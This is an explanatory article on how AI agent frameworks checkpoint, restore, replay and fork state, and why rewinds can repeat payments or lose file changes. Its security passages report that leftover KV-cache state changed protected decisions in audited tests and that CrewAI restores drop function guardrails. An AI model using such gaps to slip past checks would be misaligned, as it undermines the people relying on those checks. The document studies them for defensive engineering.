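# Checkpoint, Restore and Rewind for AI Agents: How They Work and What They Keep Safe

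## What an agent's state consists of, and what a checkpoint saves

An AI agent is a program that works through a task by repeatedly asking a language model what to do next and then doing it, such as opening a file, running a command or calling an online service. Many agents save copies of some of their state as they work, and each copy is called a *checkpoint*. To *restore* a checkpoint is to replace the current state with it, so that the agent continues from an earlier point. Engineers used the same technique for long scientific computations and telecommunication systems well before language models could run agents. It is harder to use with agents because much of their work happens in places that no checkpoint covers, such as a bank or someone's inbox, and because a language model may act differently when it repeats a step.

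Checkpoints let a program that crashes during a long run start again from the last step that succeeded. LangChain's *Checkpointers*, a documentation page for the LangGraph agent framework, lists this use along with letting a person inspect and approve a step, going back over an old run to debug it, and branching off to try an alternative. Anthropic recommends the rewind menu in its coding assistant, Claude Code, for similar purposes, such as undoing a change that introduced a bug. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentRewind* that an agent that took a wrong turn early in a long task can normally only add corrections, and by then it may have deleted a file that no correction can restore. Starting over can also mean repeating a lot of work, since the average run on their benchmark of long engineering tasks had between 50 and 337 recorded model and tool events, depending on the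 model.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the agent loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The program (not the model) carries out the call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a final message, which may take hundreds of tool calls.

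Codex sends the entire conversation with every request. These requests are stateless, meaning that the server needs no record of the previous request to answer the next one. The model's input is therefore effectively a list of items that the agent program holds. The program can easily copy that list, shorten it or restore an old version. But tool calls can have effects outside the list. As Bolin notes, the main product of a coding agent is often the code it writes on the user's machine, and shortening the list leaves that code unchanged.

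Zhuang and colleagues write the loop with two quantities, the context $c_t$ that the model reads at step $t$ and the state $s_t$ of the environment:

$$u_t \sim \pi(c_t), \qquad (s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) = \mathcal{T}(s_t, u_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(c_t, u_t, o_{t+1})$$

The model $\pi$ produces a decision $u_t$ from the context alone. The decision changes the environment and yields an observation $o_{t+1}$, and the program adds both to the context. The model therefore receives information about the environment only through the text in its context. If a restore changes only the environment or only the context, nothing in these equations corrects the mismatch until a later tool call happens to reveal it.

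### Five parts of the state

A single symbol for "the environment" hides too much, since different systems save different pieces of it. It helps to divide an agent's state into five parts:

- The *conversation*: instructions, messages, tool calls and their results.
- The *workflow position*: which steps are complete and which comes next. LangGraph stores this explicitly, in a field of each checkpoint that names the steps to run next. In a free-running loop like the one in Codex, most of it is implicit in the conversation.
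- *Files*: whatever the agent has read, written or installed on disk.
- *Running processes*: a browser, a test server, a program with half-finished results in memory.
- The *outside world*: bank accounts, mailboxes, other companies' databases, and the people who use them.

*SPROUT* (2026), a system for training software-engineering agents by branching from the middle of earlier runs, shows why it is useful to distinguish files from processes. It executes every tool call as a shell command that must finish before the next begins, and it forbids background processes. Nothing the agent started is still running at the end of a turn, so everything that lasts is on disk, and a restore only has to boot a fresh virtual machine from the saved disk. This would not work if an agent left a database server running, because some of its state would exist only in memory.

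Some of the conversation's state may also be on the model server, which can save time by keeping the intermediate results of its computation over earlier text, known as the KV cache. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests on seven open-weight model families in which the server kept this cache after the agent had abandoned a branch of its work. The leftover cache changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, although the request no longer contained the discarded text. The failure occurs only when the serving session keeps the cache after the branch is abandoned. Caches that match on the exact text of the prompt should be much less exposed.

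### The recovery boundary

Every checkpoint covers some of these parts and omits others. The *recovery boundary* is the set of state that a given checkpoint saves and restores. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, a security study that examined twelve checkpointing systems, give the idea a compact form. Treat the agent as a set of components $P_1, \dots, P_n$, each of which changes on its own: the conversation, the file system, a tool's process, and so on. A checkpoint covers a subset $K$ of them. After a restore, component $P_i$ is in the state

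$$x_i = \begin{cases} \sigma_i & \text{if } K \text{ includes } P_i \\ \rho_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

and the agent runs on from $x_1, \dots, x_n$ together with $W_{\text{now}}$. Here $\sigma_i$ is the state that the checkpoint saved. A component outside $K$ ends up in some other state $\rho_i$. It may have kept its current state, or the machine may have restarted and dropped it back to something older, or a program may have rebuilt it from another source. $W_{\text{now}}$ is the outside world as it stands at the moment of the restore, and no saved version of it exists. Even a checkpoint that covers every component of the agent leaves $W$ alone. A change that a tool call makes beyond the recovery boundary, such as a payment or a sent email, is an *outside effect*.

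Systems differ in which parts of the state they save. According to Wu and colleagues, LangGraph saves the state it manages, namely the conversation and workflow position, but not files. Cline, a coding assistant, saves the project's files and the matching position in the task history. E2B, which provides isolated machines in the cloud, saves a machine's disk and memory, including running processes, but not state that the agent framework keeps elsewhere. Claude Code lets the user choose whether to restore the code, the conversation or both, and each option gives a different $K$ from the same checkpoint.

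### An agent that pays an invoice

Take an agent that handles invoices for a company. It reads an invoice for $500, checks it against the order, gets a manager's approval, pays the supplier through the bank's online service, and files the receipt in a folder. The program saves a checkpoint after each step. (Wu and colleagues built a similar workflow in LangGraph for one of their tests.)

The approval step is an *interrupt*, a point where the run stops and waits for a person's answer. When the manager answers, the run *resumes*. A run can also resume after a crash or a restore. Suppose the run finishes, and a user then notices that the receipt went into the wrong folder and takes the session back to the checkpoint just after approval. This is a *rewind*, which some frameworks call "time travel". If the agent then runs the later steps again, that is a *replay*. LangChain's *Use time-travel*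 warns that a LangGraph replay repeats calls to models and online services instead of just reading stored results, so the results may differ. If the user first corrects the folder name in the saved state and starts a second line of execution from there, that is a *fork*, and the original run stays in the history.

Assume that the checkpoint covers the conversation and the workflow position, as a workflow framework's would. This is what the restore leaves behind:

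| Part of the state | Just after approval | At the end of the run | After the restore |
| - | - | - | - |
| Conversation | Ends with the manager's approval | Ends with the filed receipt | Ends with the manager's approval |
| Workflow position | Next step: pay | Finished | Next step: pay |
| Files | No receipt | Receipt in the wrong folder | Receipt in the wrong folder |
| Running processes | Browser logged in to the bank | Browser on the confirmation page | Browser on the confirmation page, or closed if the machine restarted |
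| Outside world | Company holds the $500 | Supplier holds the $500 | Supplier holds the $500 |

Each entry in the last column is a state that occurred at some point, but the entries never all occurred together. The conversation and the workflow position come from before the payment and everything else comes from after it, so the agent's next step is to pay again.

Widening the boundary doesn't fix this. If $K$ includes the files, restoring the checkpoint removes the receipt. The folder then matches the conversation, but the agent loses local evidence of the payment that it might have noticed if it had looked there. If $K$ also includes the running processes, the confirmation page disappears too. The agent's parts then all agree with one another, but none of them shows a payment, even though the supplier still has the money.

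A restore can go wrong in the same way while the work is still in progress. In *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that is buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, obtains approval and authorizes payment to one supplier, then restores the checkpoint to compare a second supplier. A program that checks only the restored workspace may ask for the same approval again, or go ahead with the second supplier even though payment to the first is already authorized. Zheng, Song and colleagues conclude that the facts needed to continue safely must come from a record that the agent cannot modify and that a restore does not erase.

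### Output that has already left

*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) treats the outside world as a process that exchanges messages with the system but cannot roll back. For example, a printer cannot take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine cannot recover money it has handed to a customer. Before a system sends a message to the outside world, it therefore has to make sure that it can recover the state from which it sends the message, whatever fails afterwards. In fault-tolerant computing this is called the *output commit problem*, which the survey traces to 1985.

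The outside world may be unable to repeat an incoming message, so programs usually save each one to durable storage before acting on it. In the invoice example, the manager's approval is such an input. Because the payment is an output, the program should also save the state from which it will pay to durable storage before contacting the bank.

All of that work concerns crashes, and its standard of correctness is that after recovery the system's internal state should be consistent with what outsiders saw it do. A system that meets this standard has enough information after recovery to account for the payment. In a rewind, however, the user deliberately selects a state from before the payment and sets aside the later history that matched the bank's records. A framework could therefore solve the output commit problem completely for crashes without solving it for rewinds.

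### A repeated request may not be the same request

The classical methods that replay a program from a log assume that the recovery system can identify every event whose outcome the program's state does not determine, such as the arrival of a message, and can log enough about it to reproduce it. Elnozahy and colleagues call this assumption piecewise determinism. When the system feeds the logged events back in their original order, the program passes through the same states and sends the same output. "Replay" in this older sense means exact repetition, which is nearly the opposite of what it means in LangGraph.

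Online services guard against duplicate requests with an *idempotency key*, an identifier that the client attaches to a request so that the service can recognise a repeat and not act twice. If the connection drops during a bank transfer and the client tries again with the same key, the bank finds the earlier request and does not move the money a second time. When an agent is restored from a checkpoint, this protection works only if the key survives the restore. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) observes that existing protections all assume the caller will send an identical request on a retry. In its example, an agent invents a random reference number for a $500 transfer, goes back to a checkpoint from before the transfer, and invents a different number the second time, so the bank treats the retry as a new payment.

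How often does a model write something different? Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, separate the sources of variation. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and a decoder picks one, usually with the help of pseudo-random numbers. Write $P_\theta(\cdot \mid S_r)$ for the probabilities given the agent's state at round $r$, $D_\lambda$ for the decoding procedure with its settings, and $R_r$ for the state of the random number generator. The output is then

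$$Y_r = D_\lambda\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid S_r), R_r\big)$$

If the model, context, settings, random state and numerical environment stay the same, so does the output. An ordinary checkpoint saves the context and perhaps the settings, but it usually can't control the rest, particularly when the model runs on another company's servers.

Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation in a model's output but doesn't eliminate it, even though the decoder then always takes the most probable token instead of sampling at random. Willison (2025), on his blog, quotes an analysis from the AI company Thinking Machines that attributes most of the remaining variation to server load. A server processes requests in batches whose size changes with traffic, and the batch size slightly affects the numerical results. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is chosen, and all the later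 text depends on that choice.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured the effect by sending identical prompts repeatedly at temperature zero. GPT-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did so in about 9%, so temperature zero does not guarantee identical outputs. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer. Both models are small and old, and neither was tested as an agent in the middle of a task, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

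*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models as agents, running each ten times on 19 tasks at temperature 1.0, with simulated tools that always gave the same reply to the same call. The order of tool calls was fairly stable, with an average similarity between runs of 0.87, where 1 means identical sequences. The arguments varied more, with an average similarity of 0.69 overall and 0.52 on vaguely worded tasks. These models are also old, and every run began at the start of a task rather than from a checkpoint. A restored agent is in much the same position, though, because it is given the same context a second time.

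Yagubyan calls the variation in arguments benign because it did not predict whether the agent got the task right. That seems fair for a search query or the wording of an email. But a payment's reference number is also an argument, and a bank that detects duplicates by reference number will let a repeated payment through if the number has changed. So the common pattern in those 1,140 runs, calling the same tool at the same point with slightly different arguments, is about the worst one for a restored agent that has already paid.

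A framework can avoid regenerating any step whose output it saved. For steps before the chosen checkpoint, for example, AgentRewind reads the model outputs and tool results from its log instead of running the model and tools again. Saved outputs are harder to reuse for steps after the checkpoint, because the user has often gone back so that the agent will do something different there.

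## Checkpoints, replay and forks in workflow frameworks

In a workflow framework, a developer divides an agent's task into named steps and the framework runs them. The time between steps is convenient for saving a checkpoint because the framework then has a complete record of which steps are finished and which come next. LangGraph is a good example to examine in detail. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested it alongside four other frameworks in August 2026, when its current release was 1.2.9.

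### Nodes, super-steps and checkpoints

LangGraph represents a workflow as a graph. Each *node* is a function that reads a shared state and returns changes to it, and each edge leads to the node that runs next. The state is a set of named values. A returned value normally replaces the old one, unless the developer has attached a *reducer*, a function that combines old and new, for instance by adding new entries to the end of a list. Leaving out the bodies of the five functions, the invoice workflow might look like this:

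```python
class Invoice(TypedDict):
    number: str
    amount: int
    folder: str
    payment_id: str
    notes: Annotated[list[str], add]   # reducer: new notes join the old ones

builder = StateGraph(Invoice)
for step in (read, check, approve, pay, file_receipt):
    builder.add_node(step)

order = [START, "read", "check", "approve", "pay", "file_receipt", END]
for a, b in zip(order, order[1:]):
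    builder.add_edge(a, b)

graph = builder.compile(checkpointer=checkpointer)
config = {"configurable": {"thread_id": "invoice-17"}}

graph.invoke({"number": "17", "amount": 500, "folder": "2025"}, config)  # stops at approve
graph.invoke(Command(resume="approved"), config)                         # manager answers
```

The framework runs the graph in *super-steps*. Each super-step runs every node whose turn has come, in parallel if there are several. At every super-step boundary, a storage component called the *checkpointer* saves a checkpoint in memory or in a database such as SQLite or Postgres. LangChain counts four checkpoints for a graph with two nodes in a row: an empty one, one with the user's input, and one after each node. By the same count, the five-node invoice workflow should produce seven.

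A checkpoint contains the values of the state, the names of the nodes to run next, and a pointer to the previous checkpoint. The `thread_id` identifies the history of one piece of work, here `invoice-17`, and the `checkpoint_id` identifies one point in that history. A program that gives only the `thread_id` gets the latest checkpoint. It can also ask for the full history, which LangGraph returns with the newest checkpoint first.

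A LangGraph setting determines when checkpoints are written to durable storage. In `sync` mode, LangGraph finishes writing the checkpoint before the next step starts. In `async` mode, it writes while the next step runs, which is faster but carries a small risk of losing the checkpoint in a crash. In `exit` mode, it writes only when the run ends, fails or pauses for a person. If the process running the invoice workflow crashed in `exit` mode just after the payment, the latest saved checkpoint would be from the approval pause, and a resumed run would repeat the approval and payment.

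### Replaying and forking the invoice run

A user who goes back to the checkpoint just after approval, because of the misfiled receipt, can either replay or fork:

```python
history = list(graph.get_state_history(config))
before_pay = next(s for s in history if s.next == ("pay",))

graph.invoke(None, before_pay.config)                              # replay

fixed = graph.update_state(before_pay.config, {"folder": "2026"})
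graph.invoke(None, fixed)                                          # fork
```

Passing `None` as the input makes LangGraph continue from the checkpoint. In both the replay and the fork, it skips `read`, `check` and `approve`, whose results are already in the saved state, and runs `pay` and `file_receipt` again. Both therefore pay the supplier a second time. Only the fork corrects the folder, because the replay uses the saved state, which still contains the old value. LangChain advises developers to check for earlier outside effects before a replay and to ask the user for confirmation.

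This user didn't need to go back so far. The checkpoint after the payment has `file_receipt` as its next node, and a fork from there files the receipt without touching the bank:

```python
before_filing = next(s for s in history if s.next == ("file_receipt",))
fixed = graph.update_state(before_filing.config, {"folder": "2026"})
graph.invoke(None, fixed)                                          # runs file_receipt only
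```

So the choice of checkpoint decides whether a fork is harmless, and the framework leaves that choice to whoever makes the call.

`update_state` treats the correction as if a node had returned it, and the run continues with that node's successors. LangGraph usually infers the node from the checkpoint's history, but the developer can name it with the `as_node` argument. LangChain gives three reasons to do so: several nodes may have changed the state in parallel, so LangGraph can't determine which came last; the thread may have no history yet, as in a test; or the developer may want to skip a node by marking it as already run.

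Skipping is useful when the outside world is ahead of the checkpoints. If the process died after the bank moved the money but before LangGraph saved anything, a developer could look up the payment at the bank and enter it by hand:

```python
recorded = graph.update_state(before_pay.config, {"payment_id": "P-881"}, as_node="pay")
graph.invoke(None, recorded)                                       # continues with file_receipt
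```

LangGraph cannot compare this entry with the bank's records. If the developer is mistaken, the workflow files a receipt for a payment that never happened.

Corrections also pass through reducers. A new folder name replaces the old one, but a corrected list of notes is added to the existing list, so the wrong notes remain.

`update_state` writes a new checkpoint whose parent is the one the user selected, and it leaves the original run's checkpoints in place. A thread's history is therefore a tree, and two neighbouring entries in the checkpoint list may belong to different branches. Even a plain replay adds a branch, as LangChain notes in its instructions for the server version. A program that gives only the `thread_id` gets the thread's latest checkpoint, so the next ordinary message after a fork continues the new branch.

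### Subgraphs

A node can contain a graph, called a *subgraph*. Suppose the developer moves `approve` and `pay` into a subgraph named `settle`. By default, the parent graph treats `settle` as a single super-step and keeps one checkpoint for all of it. A user who goes back can enter `settle` only at its start and must repeat both the approval and the payment. To let the user go back to a point between them, the developer must give the subgraph its own checkpointer.

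Resuming a stopped run works differently from going back to an old checkpoint. According to LangChain's *Durable execution*, a resumed run starts again at the beginning of the node that was running, not at the line of code where it stopped. If the run stopped inside a subgraph, both the parent node that called the subgraph and the node that was running inside it restart from the beginning. For example, if the parent node emails the supplier before it calls `settle`, resuming sends the email again, although the finished nodes inside `settle` do not rerun. LangGraph also lets developers write a workflow as an ordinary function, without a graph. Resuming that kind of workflow restarts the whole function from the beginning.

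### Pending writes and tasks

When several nodes run in one super-step, some may succeed and others fail. Suppose that after approval the workflow pays the supplier and updates the company's accounts in parallel, and the accounts update fails. The super-step isn't complete, so it has no checkpoint yet. To avoid losing the payment's result, LangGraph stores each node's output as soon as the node finishes and links it to the checkpoint in progress. These stored outputs are called *pending writes*. LangChain promises that resuming from that super-step won't rerun the successful nodes, so only the accounts update should repeat.

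The promise applies only to nodes that have finished. If the process dies inside `pay`, after the bank has moved the money but before the function returns, there is no output to store, so the node starts again from its first line. Pending writes also aren't full checkpoints, so a user can't fork from a point where one parallel node has finished and another hasn't. Khan also found that version 1.2.9 broke the promise by running some recorded work again after a forced kill.

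For work smaller than a node, LangGraph offers *tasks*. A task is a function whose result LangGraph stores when it completes. On a resume, the node runs from the top, but each finished task returns its stored result without running. LangChain advises developers to put every operation with an outside effect in its own task:

```python
@task
def transfer(number, amount):
    return bank.pay(amount, idempotency_key=number)

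@task
def notify(number, payment_id):
    return mail.send(f"Invoice {number} paid: {payment_id}")

def pay(state):
    payment_id = transfer(state["number"], state["amount"]).result()
    notify(state["number"], payment_id).result()
    return {"payment_id": payment_id}
```

If the process dies during `notify`, the resumed node reads the payment's result from storage and goes on to the email. A task that started but didn't finish still runs again, so LangChain also recommends idempotency keys. Here the key is the invoice number, which stays the same however many times the node runs.

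### What other frameworks save

The table compares six other mechanisms as of December 2026. Khan's August 2026 tests covered two of these frameworks, CrewAI 1.15.2 and LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2, as well as the AutoGen library (AgentChat 0.7.5). Google introduced session rewind in version 1.17.0 of its Agent Development Kit (ADK) for Python.

| Mechanism | When it saves | What it saves | Where the agent continues |
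| - | - | - | - |
| CrewAI checkpoints | After each finished task by default; after other events, such as a model call, if the developer asks | Configuration, inputs, agents' memory, task progress and outputs, event history | At the first unfinished task |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Whenever the developer's code takes a copy | Events still in progress and a store of shared values | At the pending steps; a step that was running starts from the top |
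| Google ADK session rewind | As events happen, in the session's log | The session's state and its stored files | Just before a chosen user request |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | At the end of each super-step | State of each node, messages waiting for the next super-step, open requests, shared state | At the next super-step, in the same workflow object or a new one |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | When a run pauses for approval and the program stores its state | Approvals, the application's own context, token usage, unfinished calls to nested agents | At the interrupted tool call |
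| AutoGen `save_state` | When the developer calls it | Each agent's messages, the team's conversation, whose turn is next | With the next task the developer sends |

Most of these frameworks save at boundaries they define, but the amount of work between saves varies widely. A LangGraph node may be a single function call, while a CrewAI task is a whole assignment for an agent, such as researching a subject, and may include dozens of model and tool calls. With CrewAI's default setting, a crash near the end of a task loses the record of all those calls. CrewAI can save after every model call instead, but this creates many more files.

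Google's rewind mechanism is for undoing requests, not recovering from crashes. Google's *Rewind sessions for agents* gives the example of a session with three user requests, A, B and C. Rewinding to before B undoes B and C. Both stay in the log for later inspection, but the system leaves them out of the next prompt. The rewind doesn't restore state that belongs to the user or the whole application, even if B changed it. Google leaves restoring external systems to the developer. It also warns against rewinding an active session, because the rewind updates the state, the files and the log in separate operations, and a change in between could leave them inconsistent.

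AutoGen's `save_state` essentially saves the conversation. In Microsoft's *Managing State*, a team of agents writes a poem and then, after a reset, can't give the poem's last line. After the program loads the saved state, the team answers correctly. This is enough for a chat application that needs to resume a conversation after a restart, but it doesn't protect a tool call that was in progress.

A framework can also miss state that developers keep in their own objects. A checkpoint in Microsoft's Agent Framework leaves out a custom node's internal state unless the node defines its own save and restore methods, although Microsoft describes the checkpoint as capturing the entire state of the workflow. In AutoGen, a custom agent saves an empty state unless its developer writes code to save its state. LlamaIndex also leaves out values that the developer has attached to the workflow object, according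 to its *Writing durable workflows*.

A CrewAI checkpoint can omit a safety measure called a *guardrail*, which checks a task's output. Developers can write a guardrail as text or as a function, but CrewAI saves only the text kind. A run restored from a checkpoint continues without its function guardrails unless the developer attaches them again. CrewAI warns about this when it writes the checkpoint.

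The code may also change after a run's state is saved. The OpenAI Agents SDK stores the names of the agents in a paused run and matches them to the program's current agents when the run resumes. If the developer has rewritten an agent, the run continues with the new definition. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* suggests storing a version number with the state and keeping two versions of the library installed, so that a run can resume with the code it was using when it paused, even if approval arrives late.

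### Three different promises about finished work

The frameworks also differ on whether work completed before an interruption may run again. CrewAI makes the simplest promise. In *Checkpointing*, its guide for version 1.14.2, it told developers they could "resume without re-running completed work", although it labelled the feature an early release. According to the current guide, a restored run still skips completed tasks.

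LlamaIndex explicitly makes a weaker promise, *at-least-once* execution, which means that every step eventually completes but some may run more than once. On resume, finished steps do not rerun, but steps in progress start over. LlamaIndex gives the example of a batch of 100 items, run eight at a time, in which the process dies after 60. Up to eight items then run a second time on resume. Repeating look-ups wastes a little computation, but if each item were a payment, up to eight suppliers could be paid twice. Khan adds that a LlamaIndex step can also rerun without a crash. When a step waits for an outside event, such as a person's answer, it runs again from its start once the event arrives, and LlamaIndex asks developers to make any work before the wait safe to repeat.

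Which work LangGraph repeats after a crash depends on how the developer structured the code. It doesn't rerun finished nodes, and it reuses the stored results of finished tasks, but it does rerun code in an unfinished node that isn't wrapped in a task. Two workflows that do the same things in the same order can therefore recover differently.

Khan points out that a developer who moves a payment workflow from one of these frameworks to another gets no error or warning that the rule has changed. The change would also be hard to notice in testing, since the three rules produce the same behaviour until something interrupts a run. The guarantees are not fully reliable either, because in Khan's tests both CrewAI and LangGraph repeated work they should have skipped.

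### Logging every step

*Durable execution engines* such as Temporal save a log of results instead of the state, and rebuild the state by running the program again. Companies used these engines for orders and payments before they used them for agents.

The developer divides the program into two kinds of code. *Workflow code* determines what happens next, and *activities* do any work that involves something outside the program, such as charging a card. When the workflow code calls an activity, the engine records the request, and later the result, in a log. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* follows a pizza order that looks up the distance to the customer, waits thirty minutes and sends a bill. If the process running the order dies in the middle of a piece of work, the Temporal service detects this after a timeout, ten seconds by default, and gives the work to another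 process. That process runs the workflow code from the first line. When the code requests the distance, the engine supplies the recorded answer instead of looking it up again. The engine starts running activities again only when the code gets past the end of the log.

Temporal calls this "replay", in the older sense of exact repetition. It can be written as a formula. Let $x$ be the workflow's input and $r_1, \dots, r_k$ the results recorded so far. The workflow code is a function $f$ that produces the next request:

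$$c_{k+1} = f(x, r_1, \dots, r_k)$$

After a crash with $m$ results in the log, the engine recomputes the requests $c_1, \dots, c_m$, compares each with the logged request and supplies the recorded result. It starts carrying out requests again at $c_{m+1}$. The engine doesn't need a snapshot of the program's variables because running $f$ on the same results recreates them.

This works only if $f$ returns the same request every time it gets the same arguments. Temporal gives a counterexample, a workflow that draws a random number and waits four hours if the number is 50 or more. On the first run it draws 84 and starts a timer. When the code runs again, it draws 14 and skips to the next activity. The log has a timer at that position, so the requests don't match and the engine can't continue. By default, the engine keeps retrying until someone corrects the code. The AI company Mistral, whose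 workflow product works the same way, notes that even reading the current time in workflow code can cause such a mismatch.

A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a model call in workflow code could also make the rebuilt run depart from its log. The model call therefore has to be an activity. Its answer is then recorded as one of the $r_i$, and the rest of the agent loop, which only acts on that answer, can be deterministic. A further reason tool calls have to be activities is that the engine reruns workflow code every time it rebuilds the state. A payment made directly from that code would go out again on each rebuild, even if it had succeeded the first time.

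An engine doesn't enforce all of this automatically. In Temporal's *OpenAI Agents SDK integration*, model calls always become activities, but an ordinary function tool runs as workflow code unless the developer wraps it as an activity. Tools that the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tool servers, run on servers that Temporal doesn't control. If the server keeps information between calls and its session drops, Temporal cannot recreate that information. The integration also excludes OpenAI's local shell and computer-use tools, because they depend on one long-lived process on one machine.

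### Are checkpoints enough?

LangChain tells developers that a LangGraph workflow with a checkpointer already has durable execution. *Checkpoints Are Not Durable Execution* (Schneider, 2026) disputes this, arguing that a checkpoint is only a save point. Somebody still has to notice that a process died, find the right thread, restart it, and make sure nobody else is doing the same. Schneider later extended the criticism to Microsoft's framework in *Still Not Durable*. He is the chief technology officer of Diagrid, which has a commercial interest in Dapr Workflows, the engine the first post recommends. Van Dongen makes much the same argument on behalf of Restate, which also sells such an engine, in *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency*, and estimates that checkpoints leave 80% of the hard work to the developer, but doesn't explain the figure.

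LangChain's own instructions support the point about noticing failures. To recover, the developer's program calls the graph again with the same thread and no input, and the checkpointer library does nothing until then. Schneider's warning about simultaneous restarts also has support. Khan, an independent researcher, found that several processes resuming the same paused run could each carry out the step that was waiting for approval.

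Van Dongen's argument about boundaries is weaker, at least against LangGraph. Van Dongen describes a tool that calls a service, sends an email and writes to a database, and that crashes after the email. A restart from the checkpoint runs all three operations, because nothing recorded that the first two had happened. This is true of plain calls inside a node, but if each call is a LangGraph task, the first two results are already stored, much as they would be in an engine's log. Van Dongen also imagines ten research agents working in parallel, of which the sixth fails after five have finished, and concedes that how much work gets repeated depends on the framework. LangGraph's pending writes are designed for that case. Some of Schneider's criticism is also out of date. Schneider wrote in the February post that CrewAI developers must write their own code to skip completed steps, but CrewAI's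 checkpoints now skip completed tasks.

Changes to the code are a more serious problem. In van Dongen's example, a tool rates the risk of fraud from 0 to 10, and a new version rates it from 0 to 100. An agent that got a 10 from the old tool, paused for approval and resumed under the new code would mistake the highest possible risk for a low one. Ordinary checkpoints contain nothing that would reveal this error. A log wouldn't necessarily reveal it either, because the engine compares requests, and the request for a risk score is the same in both versions. Van Dongen's solution is to tie each run to the code version it started on, which is a separate feature from the log.

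An engine does not prevent repeated outside effects by itself. Diagrid's *Durable Execution* acknowledges that a process may die after a provider has charged a card but before the engine has recorded the result, in which case the engine may run the charge again. LangGraph tasks have the same gap between acting and recording. An engine limits this gap to one activity, but developers still need idempotency keys to keep a retry from repeating the effect.

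For a long-running agent that handles money, the vendors seem right in their main conclusion that something outside the process has to supervise it and that a checkpointer does not. Developers can add this supervision without abandoning their framework. Temporal's *LangGraph integration* explains that Temporal can run LangGraph workflows, with each node or task declared as either an activity or workflow code. LangGraph then needs only its in-memory checkpointer. LlamaIndex offers a similar option, running its workflows on DBOS, an engine that saves every change of step.

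Schneider and van Dongen both write about crashes, however, and not about forks, where the user wants later steps to run again. Khan's definition of exactly-once covers forks by applying to each branch separately. An effect may happen once on the original run and once more on a fork, because the user asked for the second run. A framework that pays the invoice again after a fork therefore still meets this definition. Preventing the second payment requires a way to recognise the duplicate across branches, such as an idempotency key that the bank has already received.

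## Restoring files and whole sandboxes

Restoring a workflow framework's checkpoint does not restore the agent's files. A coding assistant mostly changes files, so a rewind that didn't restore them would be nearly useless. Coding assistants therefore save files as well, in one of two ways.

In the first, the assistant's edit tool copies each file just before changing it, and a rewind puts the copy back. This takes little storage because the assistant copies only the files it edits. But it makes a copy only when its own tool does the editing, so if a file changes in any other way, there may be nothing to put back.

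The second method uses Git, which most developers already use to record versions of a project, called *commits*. The assistant sets up a second Git repository in a hidden folder and commits the workspace to it as the agent works, which keeps these commits out of the project's own history. Each commit covers whatever is in the workspace at that moment, including changes made by shell commands or a person. Git stores identical files only once, so repeated commits of a mostly unchanged project take up little extra space. But Cline's *Checkpoints* warns that on very large repositories the commits can take up a lot of storage and slow the assistant down.

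### What a Claude Code rewind restores

Claude Code uses the copying method. According to Anthropic, it backs up a file before any of its three editing tools (Write, Edit and NotebookEdit) changes the file. Each user prompt creates one checkpoint, however many edits the agent makes in response.

To rewind, the user types `/rewind` or presses Esc twice, picks an earlier prompt from a list, and chooses what to restore. Restoring the code returns edited files to their earlier contents and deletes files that the editing tools have created since. Restoring the conversation removes the later messages, leaves the files unchanged, and puts the selected prompt back in the input box for rewording. The user can also restore both. The options that restore code appear only if Claude Code has tracked file changes to undo. A developer who controls Claude Code from another program can call `rewindFiles()`,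 which restores only files. Restoring just the code or just the conversation can leave the agent relying on test results for code that is no longer there.

A user who wants to keep the current session and try something else beside it can fork the session with `/branch`.

Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. It deletes a session's snapshots about 30 days after the session last saved one, unless the user changes that period. Checkpoints remain available after the user closes and reopens the session. If the user selects a prompt whose snapshots are gone, the restore can fail with a message saying that no files were restored.

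Anthropic lists several kinds of change that a rewind normally leaves in place:

- Changes that shell commands make, such as deleting, moving or overwriting a file.
- Most edits by *subagents*, which are helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a task. The exception is a skill (a packaged set of instructions) that runs as a subagent in the foreground, and skills of this kind run in the background by default.
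- Edits that the user makes by hand or that another session makes, unless they happen to be in a file that this session also edited.
- Files that the project reaches through a symbolic or hard link, which are ways of giving one file several names or locations. Claude Code skips these and reports how many it skipped. Before version 2.1.216 it wrote and deleted through the links, so a rewind could alter a file stored outside the project.

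Users can easily overlook that a rewind doesn't undo subagents' work, because they gave the task to one assistant and see one session. A rewind therefore undoes less of a task when the main agent delegates more of it. Anthropic advises users to keep using Git for permanent history.

### An edit, a deletion and a rewind

Suppose a payment program has two settings files, and the older one, `legacy.py`, contains the address of the bank's online service. A developer asks Claude Code to merge `legacy.py` into `settings.py` and then delete `legacy.py`. The agent reads both files, adds the bank's address to `settings.py` with its Edit tool, and runs the shell command `rm legacy.py`. The tests then fail for an unrelated reason, and the developer rewinds to the prompt, restoring both code and conversation.

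| | Before the prompt | When the agent finished | After the rewind |
| - | - | - | - |
| `settings.py` | Without the bank's address | With the bank's address | Without the bank's address |
| `legacy.py` | With the bank's address | Deleted | Deleted |
| Conversation | Ends before the request | Includes the edit and the deletion | Ends before the request |

Throughout the original run, at least one of the two files contained the address. After the rewind, neither does, and the conversation no longer includes the deletion that would explain why. If the developer sends the same prompt again, the agent will look for a file that isn't there.

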